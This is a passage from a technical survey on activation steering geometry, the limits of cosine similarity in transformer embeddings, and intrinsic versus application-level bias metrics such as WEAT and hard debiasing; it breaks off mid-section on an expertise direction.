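### The best direction changes with the context

For a given context, the direction that promotes a concept most efficiently is

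v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹ JᵀFr

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that makes the inverse stable. The vector JᵀFr points where the concept's probability rises fastest, and the inverse of G favours directions that disturb the predictions less. Every ingredient except r depends on the context. Shafran and Geva computed v* for each concept in eight neutral texts and compared the results. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were almost at right angles to each other. They became more alike in later layers, and more alike than directions for different concepts, but in most of the models their cosine stayed below 0.2.

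A low cosine is weak evidence here that the directions differ in effect. The inverse of G magnifies the components that hardly affect the output, so two versions of v* could look very different and still do the same thing. Shafran and Geva therefore also took directions from one context and measured their alignment in another. These directions had less than a tenth of the alignment of the new context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers. This confirms that the directions also differ in effect. It doesn't show that every fixed direction must work badly, because a direction fitted to a single context is likely to transfer worse than an average over many.

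Indeed, averages are useful. Shafran and Geva averaged G over their training examples, kept the 128 most sensitive directions, and trained linear probes that could use only those. Compared with ordinary probes, these "causal probes" improved the median steering score by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Their median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe learns must therefore lie along directions that help to recognise the concept but do little to the output. On the other hand, the causal probes often performed only about as well as the simple difference between means, so the method mostly repairs a weakness of probes. (The Jacobian lens, a method for reading vectors as words, likewise averages Jacobians over many contexts.)

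Alignment can itself be written as a kind of cosine. If G is invertible and λ is zero, it is proportional to

vᵀGv* / √(vᵀGv × v*ᵀGv*)

which is the cosine between v and v* with G inserted into every dot product. The constant of proportionality is the same for every v in a given context. So an angle can measure how well a direction promotes a concept, provided that the model's own sensitivities define the angle and that one computes it afresh for each context.

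### Probing and steering at the softmax

At the last layer, G is the causal inner product's Σ with each token weighted by its current probability. In their 2026 work on the softmax, Park and colleagues use this matrix to explain what goes wrong when a researcher steers by adding a trained probe to the hidden vector.

They describe each prediction in two ways: by the hidden vector h, and by the average unembedding row, φ = Σ_t p_t u_t. A probe w transforms as the unembedding rows do, so it belongs with φ, but ordinary steering adds it to h. Park and colleagues propose "dual steering", which adds w to φ. For a small step this means solving

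C Δh = εw

where C is the weighted covariance and ε is a small number.

A made-up example shows the difference. After "He is my", let a model give "father" a probability of 60%, "mother" 10% and "friend" 30%, with the unembedding rows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The probe w = (1, 0) measures the log-odds of "mother" over "father". Dual steering moves h along (1, −0.86) instead. Both steps raise those log-odds at the same rate, but the first-order changes in probability are quite different:

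| Direction added to h | "father" | "mother" | "friend" | Predicted KL for a step of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), ordinary steering | −0.24 | +0.06 | +0.18 | 0.12 |
| (1, −0.86), dual steering | −0.086 | +0.086 | 0 | 0.043 |

Adding the probe moves three quarters of the lost probability to "friend", which is unrelated to the change from male to female. Dual steering moves all of it to "mother".

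Park and colleagues prove that, among all hidden vectors with the same probe reading, dual steering finds the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions. Dual steering also changes the unrelated part of the prediction as little as possible if the concept is separable, meaning that the odds of "mother" over "father" equal those of "aunt" over "uncle", and so on for every pair.

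Tests of dual steering used Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as verb endings and switching from English to French, and MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. Both ordinary and dual steering produced the target concept, but dual steering changed the rest of the distribution less. For example, one prompt ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering towards third-person verbs gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" before the verb changed, whereas dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

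Ordinary steering sometimes did nearly as well, typically when the direction was a difference between mean hidden vectors. This fits Yao and colleagues' distinction between probes and steering vectors, since a difference between hidden vectors is already something one can add to h. Even so, the ranking of unrelated tokens could change considerably. The theory also assumes that the probe's reading determines the concept's probability everywhere, which may not hold for a probe trained on limited data.

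The same work shows that points on the straight line between two hidden vectors don't always produce a mixture of their predictions. Halfway between the vectors for a context where the likely next word is "Paris" and one where it is "Berlin", both names lose probability, and words that would fit either context, such as "the" and "called", gain it. The halfway point in φ gives an even mixture of the two predictions.

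### Carrying the geometry back to earlier layers

Park and colleagues left the intermediate layers to future research. Wang and colleagues extend the method to these layers by using the full G. They steer along G⁻¹q, with some regularisation, where q is the gradient of the concept score at the layer being steered. They recompute the direction as the activation moves, although in the larger models they hold the Jacobian fixed to save time.

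Wang and colleagues compared their procedure with five existing methods on three verb endings, always at the same final probability of the concept. They measured side effects as KL divergence among unrelated tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the other methods' median side effects were 1.4 to 6.5 times as large as those of their procedure. At the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they were 1.8 to 3.6 times as large. To isolate the contribution of the matrix G, Wang and colleagues also replaced it with the identity matrix. This raised the side effects of their procedure by factors of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5 in the three models.

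About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, G was less uneven and the advantage over the identity matrix was no longer significant. This agrees with the earlier evidence that ordinary geometry is more reliable in late layers. In GPT-2 Small, however, the advantage persisted at the deepest layer tested.

These factors may seem small for a matrix whose sensitivities differ by millions. Wang and colleagues explain why with an exact result for the quadratic model. If e is the difference between a chosen step and the best step with the same effect on the concept, the extra penalty is ½ eᵀGe. An error along an insensitive direction adds almost nothing to the penalty, however much it lowers the cosine with the best direction. They conclude that this cosine is the wrong way to judge a steering vector. The uneven sensitivities that make the cosine unreliable also partly protect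 practitioners who use ordinary directions.

Picozzi reports larger reductions. Across 18 combinations of model and objective, steps guided by G accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than ordinary gradient steps with the same effect on the objective. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who compared only unrelated tokens at the end of the path, while Picozzi added up changes in the whole prediction along it. Picozzi also tested whether G predicts the effect of setting a single sparse autoencoder feature to zero. In 303 such ablations in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the predicted KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured one. The correlation for the feature's activation strength was 0.896, so this simpler measure was already a good guide in this case.

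G is usually too close to singular to invert, so researchers first add a multiple of the identity matrix. The identity treats all coordinates alike, so the result again depends on which coordinates are used. Picozzi found that the regularised direction barely changed under new coordinates when the added matrix was transformed to match, but shifted substantially when the identity was used again. Using G also takes much more computation than a cosine. Wang and colleagues avoid building G and compute only its products with vectors, but each case in their larger models still takes the equivalent of several hundred partial runs of the model.

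### Where the first-order account breaks down

All of this describes small steps, but useful steering often requires large ones. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that a push can be too weak to change behaviour or strong enough to damage the model's performance. Picozzi found that the predictions became less accurate as the steps grew. The measured advantage of G-guided steps over ordinary ones was 92% of the predicted advantage for the smallest of three step sizes, 86% for the middle one and 76% for the largest.

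Other results are more encouraging. Shafran and Geva found that predicted and observed KL divergence agreed closely for steps from 0.3 to 128 in length, though they used random directions, which move the output less than concept directions do. In a small artificial model, Wang and colleagues took steps 82 to 1,183 times longer than the distance within which their theory guarantees the predicted KL divergence. The median cosine between their direction and the exact best one was still at least 0.997. G may therefore identify a good direction even where it no longer gives the size of the effect, but it could work less well in a trained transformer than in this model.

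Saturation causes a more serious failure. When a model is almost certain of the next token, every entry of F is close to zero, and so is G. If the Paris–Rome model starts at (10, 5), where Paris has a probability of 99.995%, and the second entry moves to −5, the predicted KL divergence is 0.009. The true value is about 10, because Rome now has the probability that Paris had. The direction hardly matters by the local account, even though a long enough step along it reverses the model's answer.

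Saturation also interferes with dual steering. If the model assigns probability only to "father" and "uncle", the weighted covariance contains no variation between male and female words, and the equation for Δh has no solution. Park and colleagues regularise the covariance, which first makes the model's predictions less certain, until the female words become probable enough to steer towards.

When the model generates more than one token, a changed word becomes part of the text and affects everything after it. Shafran and Geva extend their formula to later positions by adding up the effects, but they hold the intervening words fixed when they compute the Jacobians. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for responses of a fixed length, ignoring the altered text introduces only a second-order error in the gradient of the KL divergence. They add that this result gives no guarantee for large interventions.

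Large steps may also work by a different mechanism. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that steering moves an activation from one basin, a region to which the model tends to return nearby activations, into another. In its example, one basin leads to English words and the other to Chinese words. If this is right, derivatives taken inside the first basin cannot show what lies beyond its edge. The paper reports better control when each step's length was chosen to land the activation at the bottom of the next basin than when a fixed strength was used. Some activations, mainly those partway through a word, did not produce Chinese at any strength.

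*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also finds that steering along a straight line can move activations through regions where the model behaves unnaturally. Steering along the curved surface on which ordinary activations lie changes the outputs in a natural order. Searching for activations that would produce this sequence of outputs largely recovered the same surface. The arrangement of a model's activations can therefore be a good guide to its behaviour even where the angle between two activations is not.

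## What cosine picks up in trained embeddings

A cosine depends only on how a model's vectors are arranged. Much of that arrangement reflects meaning, but some reflects other things, such as how often a word occurs in the training text.

### Common words look less alike than they are

In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) measured how word frequency affects cosine similarity in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. They used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "carry" has different meanings in a sentence about carrying camping gear and one about how sound carries over water. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the word's vectors from the last four layers. They then took the cosine between the two averages.

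Cosine between two uses of a word was lower for more common words, even when the meaning was the same. Each doubling of frequency lowered it by about 0.01, after controls for the word's number of senses, its form and its part of speech. A word a thousand times as common as another has gone through ten doublings, which would lower its cosine by about 0.1. The comparison with the experts counted every pair with a cosine above 0.8 as having the same meaning, a cutoff tuned on the experts' labels. Among the most common tenth of the words, the experts judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, while the cosine rule counted only 25%. A second dataset, with human ratings from 1 to 10, showed a similar effect between different words.

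Zhou and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that BERT gives a word a new vector in every context. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and found the smallest ball containing all ten vectors. The ball's radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. When a common word's vectors spread over a larger ball, more of them can fall at too wide an angle from another word's vector to pass the similarity cutoff. Zhou and colleagues worked this out only in two dimensions and present it as a conjecture. The problem also has no easy correction, since adding frequency to a linear model that already predicted human ratings from cosine raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

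Human judgements of meaning are a different standard from causal effect, though. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that words such as "the" and "of" have some of the most variable vectors, although they have few senses. Because these words occur in very different contexts, a low cosine between two uses of "the" may reflect a real difference in what the model is about to predict. The role of word frequency may also vary between models. According to *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021), frequency is clearly visible in the two directions of greatest variation in BERT, but not in GPT-2.

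### What counts as a high cosine

If vectors pointed in random directions, their cosines would be close to zero. To see how close, place one vector of length 1 along the first axis. Its cosine with another vector of length 1 is then the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates sum to 1, so each square is 1/d on average, and the typical size of the cosine is

1/√d

For d = 2,304 this is 1/48, or about 0.021, which is the baseline mentioned earlier.

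Real vectors are rarely this evenly spread. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the vectors that neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream at different tokens. For 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.016, but the measured value was 0.033, about what random vectors in 940 dimensions would produce. A cosine of −0.1 was therefore about three standard deviations from the average, rather than the six that the formula implies.

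Vectors in the residual stream often point in similar directions, so even unrelated ones have a high cosine. This is called anisotropy, and Ethayarajh measures it as the average cosine between randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, this average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random pairs average 0.99, two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts each layer's average from a cosine before interpreting it.

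Vectors in newer models are as closely aligned as those in older ones. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the layers they focused on, the average cosine between random vectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 and was highest in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. In most of the model families, the average rose soon after the input and dropped sharply in the last two layers, whereas in GPT-2 it had peaked at the end.

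The baseline also depends on which vectors one compares. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) uses only the last vector of each prompt, and reports average cosines of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but 0.8 for Pythia. Input embeddings usually have much lower average cosines. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) found averages from 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) to 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M. A baseline is therefore useful only if it comes from the same model, layer and kind of vector.

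Shravan subtracted the average vector from each embedding table, then looked up the nearest neighbours of some test words. For "run" in DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest were all versions of "run" with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, not "running" or "runner". In the two groups of test words that gave the cleanest comparison, such variants made up about two thirds of the five nearest neighbours across six models. High cosine in these tables therefore mostly indicates the same word written differently.

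Shravan also trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 and gave it 110 prompts, each with and without a one-character typo. The final vectors for the two versions had an average cosine of 0.86, but the typo changed the model's top prediction in 53% of the pairs.

### A few coordinates can make up most of the cosine

Cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so each coordinate's contribution is easy to calculate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated these contributions for random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which date from 2018 or 2019 and have 768 dimensions. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied at least 99%. They call these coordinates rogue dimensions.

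Rogue dimensions often changed which pairs looked most alike, whereas a large but constant coordinate would only raise every cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the cosines computed without it explained only about 5% of the variance in the original cosines. Many rogue dimensions responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text.

They then set each coordinate to zero in one late layer at a time and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often had more effect than ordinary ones, but nowhere near in proportion to their share of the cosine.

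The logit formula shows how this can happen at the last layer. Setting coordinate i of the normalised final vector h to zero changes the logit of token t by

−h_i u_(t,i)

If u_(t,i) is nearly the same for every token, this barely changes the probabilities, however large h_i is, as with the first entry in the Paris–Rome model.

### Why deleting a few coordinates can still ruin a model

In the same year, *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reported a seemingly opposite result. Setting two outlier coordinates to zero in the output of all 12 layers of BERT raised its prediction error (cross-entropy loss) from 2.30 to 4.53. The same change raised RoBERTa's loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Removing two random coordinates had almost no effect.

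Much of the disagreement comes from deleting the outliers at different layers. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed them only in BERT's last layer, the model kept working. Removing them in the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, and including earlier layers did more damage. Later layers may rely on the outliers, so deleting them at every layer can disrupt more than deleting them at the end, which affects only the readout.

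Research on massive activations supports this account. These are single coordinates that reach around a thousand times the average size at just a few tokens, often the first. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows that they typically arise in a transformer's early layers and the residual stream carries them forward. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-4B, the vector at such a token points in almost the same direction whatever the input. One can therefore learn almost nothing about the input texts from the cosine between two of these vectors.

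Models may still need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes two small models designed with a separate, protected channel for the answer. Both models recreated the massive activation inside that channel, which the paper presents as evidence that the activation serves a function.

The choice of layer can't explain everything, however. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied eight more recent models and removed outliers only at the last layer. They defined an outlier as a coordinate with an extreme value on at least half of all inputs, and set all of a model's outliers to zero at once. The results for five of the models were:

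| Model | Coordinates removed | Next-word accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In most of the models, the outliers raised the scores of very common tokens such as "the", which is a sensible default because "the" and "a" were the right answer 7.5% of the time. Other coordinates could outweigh the outliers when a rarer word fit the context. In OPT-13B, the outliers' contributions to the score of the token they favoured cancelled out.

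These results fit the logit formula. A large coordinate matters at the last layer if the unembedding rows differ along it, as they do here between common and rare tokens, but not otherwise. We can't tell which case applies from the coordinate's size, and so not from its share of the cosine either. The number of coordinates removed at once also matters. Macocco and colleagues removed up to 38 together, while Timkey and van Schijndel removed one at a time.

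### What centring and rescaling can repair

The simplest remedy is centring, which subtracts the average vector μ. This undoes any shift that all the vectors share, like the one that gave the Paris and Rome rows a cosine of 0.98. Centring fails when a dominant coordinate varies widely around zero. Take the four vectors (50, 1), (50, −1), (−50, 1) and (−50, −1). Their average is already zero, so centring changes nothing, and the first two keep a cosine of 0.999. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σ_i:

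z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

The first two vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested such remedies against human ratings of word similarity. Centring helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary a lot. Standardising was the most reliable and improved agreement with the ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. After standardising, late layers did about as well as middle layers, so their apparent loss of information about word meaning had come from the similarity measure.

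Many models don't need an alternative to cosine. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared cosine with 18 other simple measures on 19 sentence-embedding models, using human labels for pairs of sentences. In the ten models with well-spread vectors, which include most of those trained specifically for comparing texts, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001. The improvement was 0.055 in the nine models whose vectors are crowded together.

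Parupudi tested whether the crowded directions were responsible by removing the ten directions of greatest variation. Cosine's rank correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417 in the crowded models but fell by 0.014 in the well-spread ones, where those directions carried useful information. Removing ten random directions from the crowded models made little difference. It is therefore worth checking how crowded a model is before applying a correction.

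None of these corrections takes the later layers into account. Standardising gives every coordinate the same spread, whether or not the model uses it, and whitening uses the covariance of the vectors, not the Jacobian. Either can therefore amplify a direction that barely varies and has no effect on the output. Timkey and van Schijndel, like Parupudi, judged their corrections by human ratings, and better agreement with those ratings does not show that a corrected cosine predicts the effect of an intervention.

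Holmström and colleagues link cosine more closely to behaviour. For each token, they found the five nearest neighbours by cosine and counted how many came from other languages. A score built from these counts had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well models trained on a task in English performed it in other languages. The correlation also held within model families and when they controlled for model size. Centring the vectors before finding neighbours changed the score by only 0.003 on average, so the order of neighbours can be informative even when nearly every cosine is close to 1. Holmström and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, since richer training data could improve both the score and the performance.

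## Bias in embeddings and bias in applications

Social bias is a useful test case for cosine similarity because researchers have measured it both in the vectors and in what applications do with them. An intrinsic bias metric uses only the vectors, for example to check whether "engineer" lies closer to "he" than to "she". An extrinsic metric uses an application's output, for example to check whether the application makes more mistakes about women than about men. Much of the early work reduced intrinsic bias in the hope that extrinsic bias would fall too.

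### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most common intrinsic metric is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) modelled it on a psychological test of how quickly people pair words. For instance, people pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with pleasant words. WEAT replaces speed with the cosine similarity between word embeddings.

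The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For a target word w, the association is

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

In this made-up case, X contains the first two jobs, Y the last two, A male words and B female words:

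| Target word | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| engineer | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| librarian | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The mean of s is 0.10 for X and −0.15 for Y, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.148, so d = 0.25 / 0.148 = 1.69, where the maximum is 2. If every value of s were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.69. A high d therefore means the two sets separate cleanly, even if the cosines differ very little.

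Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The effect size was 1.50 for associating flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, 1.41 for associating European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones, and 1.81 for associating male names with career and female names with family. A related score for single words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in 50 occupations, so the vectors clearly reflect some facts about society.

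Researchers had good reasons to expect such vectors to produce biased behaviour. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a simple program that rates a film review by adding up how close each word is to positive and negative words. Replacing a European American name with an African American one would lower the rating. This effect is certain because the program calculates the rating directly from comparisons of vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) imagine a search engine that uses word vectors to rank computer science students' web pages. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, John's could rank higher.

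Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also report that when Google Translate turned Turkish sentences about people's jobs, written with a genderless pronoun, into English, the gender association of the job's word vector almost perfectly predicted whether the translation used "he" or "she". But the vectors came from GloVe, and Google Translate could have learned the same stereotypes from its own training text, so the correlation doesn't show that any vector caused the choice of pronoun.

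### Making embeddings more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier research that had tested whether reducing bias in embeddings reduces it in applications. They trained two kinds of embedding, word2vec and fastText, which give each word a single vector whatever its context. They then changed the bias in two ways:

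- **Changing the training text.** To reduce bias, they removed some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper". To increase it, they removed sentences that went against the stereotype. They never removed more than 5% of the text.
- **Changing the finished vectors.** An algorithm called Attract-Repel pulls chosen pairs of words together and pushes others apart. To reduce bias, it moved "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". To increase bias, it did the reverse.

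For each version, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues calculated WEAT, froze the vectors and trained an application on them. One application worked out which person a pronoun refers to, a task called coreference resolution. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to link "she" to the farmer, but succeed when the pronoun is "he". The other application detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They measured each application's bias as the gap between groups in precision (how many of the system's positive answers are right) or recall (how many of the true cases it finds).

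The experiments produced hundreds of trained models and 32 comparisons, one for each combination of task, type of bias, embedding algorithm, WEAT word list and performance measure. The comparisons showed no consistent correlation. English coreference came closest, with moderate positive correlations for word2vec but none for fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship. For recall, the correlation was positive when the finished vectors had been changed and negative when the training text had been changed, so the two cancelled out. Precision showed no correlation with either method.

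The Spanish models showed no positive correlation overall for bias against women or against migrants. For gender, precision with fastText had a moderate negative correlation with WEAT. The Spanish results are weaker evidence because there were fewer data points and most of them lay close together. In a direct translation of the English word lists into Spanish, almost all the nouns for both science and art are grammatically feminine, and words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore wrote new lists that balanced grammatical gender.

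They suggest that fastText behaved less predictably because it builds each word's vector from fragments of its spelling, so changing one word also affects others that share those fragments. There is also a more general reason not to expect a close link between WEAT and bias in the application. As with the rescaled recommender, a change of coordinates could alter WEAT a great deal without affecting what the application can compute, because the application's first layer can learn to undo the change.

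### Did the two metrics measure the same bias?

Katô and Miyao (2024) raise a simpler objection in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. One of the WEAT lists in the earlier study measures whether mathematics is closer to male words and the arts to female words. The coreference test, WinoBias, is about jobs. An embedding could be biased about school subjects and not about jobs, so a low correlation between the two scores would not be surprising.

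Katô and Miyao took their word lists from the application tests themselves. For coreference, they used the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, together with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words that were unusually common in hateful tweets, or in tweets associated with each group, and selected from these by hand. They generated 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias, more than twice as many data points as in the earlier study. The table gives the range of rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the gaps in precision, recall and F1 (a score that combines the two), for word2vec and fastText together:

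| Application test | Matched word lists | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, matching the lists raised the correlation from almost zero to strong. It also raised the correlations for a second intrinsic metric, which trains a small classifier on the vectors, to between 0.56 and 0.67.

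However, the new lists changed both what WEAT measured and which words Katô and Miyao altered, because they used expanded versions of the same lists to choose which words to make more or less biased. With the matched lists, they moved the jobs in the coreference test towards or away from male and female words, and both metrics changed. With the standard lists, they mostly moved words about careers, family, science and the arts, which may have left the tested jobs almost where they were. The strong correlation therefore shows that moving the relevant words changes the application's behaviour and that WEAT tracks how far they have moved, but not that WEAT would correctly rank unaltered embeddings.

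An application can be unfair even when its embeddings have a WEAT score of zero. At that score, the coreference system's F1 was about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others. Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the application test with WEAT.

The low correlations for hate speech remain even with matched lists. Katô and Miyao suggest that the task is responsible. A coreference system has to link a pronoun to a job, which resembles what WEAT measures. A hate speech detector has to judge a whole tweet, and a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. There may still be a weak effect. Katô and Miyao predicted how precision and recall would shift if the detector associated one group with hateful words, and all eight correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision and recall had the expected sign. However, only one had a p-value below 0.05, and the eight were not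 independent.

A WEAT score thus depends on both the embedding and the word list. It can predict an application's bias only if the list contains the words the application might get wrong and the application uses their vectors roughly as cosine similarity does. Coreference probably meets the second condition better than most tasks do.

### Removing the gender direction

Another approach is to delete gender from the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten differences such as "she" minus "he" and found the direction g along which they varied most. Their method, hard debiasing, sets the component along g to zero in every word that should be neutral, then rescales the vector to length 1. A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word is equally close to both. In a test on 150 automatically generated analogies, the share that most raters judged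 stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias could still be recovered after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original bias 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% of the time after. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before debiasing. Both tests used the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the bias of an average word would be harder to recover.

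The dot product shows why so much survived. Write w⊥ for the part of w at right angles to g. For two words w and v,

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w⊥ · v⊥

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average absolute cosine of 0.08 between g and 327 occupations. For two occupations with this value, the first term is only 0.0064 in size, so deleting it barely changes how close they are. "Nurse" remains near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and one can still estimate a word's bias from its neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg found that, across the vocabulary, the share of male-biased words among a word's nearest neighbours correlated at 0.69 with its original bias after debiasing, compared with 0.74 before. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noticed such indirect bias, for example in the closeness of "receptionist" to "softball".

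Removing a direction therefore does not necessarily remove its effect. After hard debiasing, an application cannot infer a neutral word's gender from g, but it can learn to infer it from other directions that vary with gender, as Gonen and Goldberg's classifier did. An application trained before the deletion may have relied on g and might become less biased, whereas one trained afterwards can learn to use those other directions.

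Gonen and Goldberg tested whether the information was recoverable, but not whether a working application uses it. They argue that a program for screening résumés could easily use it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left hard debiasing out of their experiments because they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing the application's bias. That seems likely for applications trained on the debiased vectors, but neither study tested it.

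### Comparing language models

Evidence is mixed on whether internal and behavioural bias agree more closely in language models, even though the later layers train together with the vectors. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier work that found weak correlations after fine-tuning (further training on a task) but stronger ones when researchers adapted the model through its prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the conflict to mismatched metrics. One earlier study measured internal bias by the probability a model assigned to stereotypical sentences in one dataset, but measured behaviour by running a stereotype classifier on another. Katô and Miyao's objection applies here too. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) notes that anisotropy also makes cosine-based tests less reliable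 in these models.

Some internal measures track behaviour. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) calculates a bias score from a model's representations of concepts. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score correlated positively with every behavioural metric tested, and almost perfectly with one of them. This is good evidence that a well-chosen internal measure can be a proxy for behaviour, at least in some models, but it doesn't show whether changing the representations would change the behaviour.

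*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to job postings to support its findings about chat models used in recruitment, and found effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The vectors came from separate embedding models, so they may correlate with the chat models' behaviour but can't have caused it. The paper therefore treats the WEAT results as indirect evidence.

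Even within the same model, a strong association may have no effect on decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent language models on Chilean surnames, some of which suggest membership of the elite. The study measured associations by prompting rather than by cosine similarity. Given only a surname, each model divided 100 points of probability among possible universities and schools, ranked by status. On average, elite surnames received between 6 and 62 more points for high-status outcomes than common surnames. The models then scored candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid, using profiles that differed only in the name.

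In five of the eight models, the effect of an elite surname on these scores was small enough to pass a practical equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Across models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models, this is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one. The effects were also so small that there was little variation to predict. Individual models are more informative than the correlation. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its decisions were practically the same for both groups of names.

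### Changing the bias inside one model

A correlation across models can't show whether an internal association can influence a decision. Testing this requires changing the association within a model and checking whether the decision changes too. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, did this with a direction for expertise. To find this direction, they subtracted a model's average activation for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from its average for sentences that express long experience. They then projected other activations onto the direction to measure how expert the model represented the user as being.

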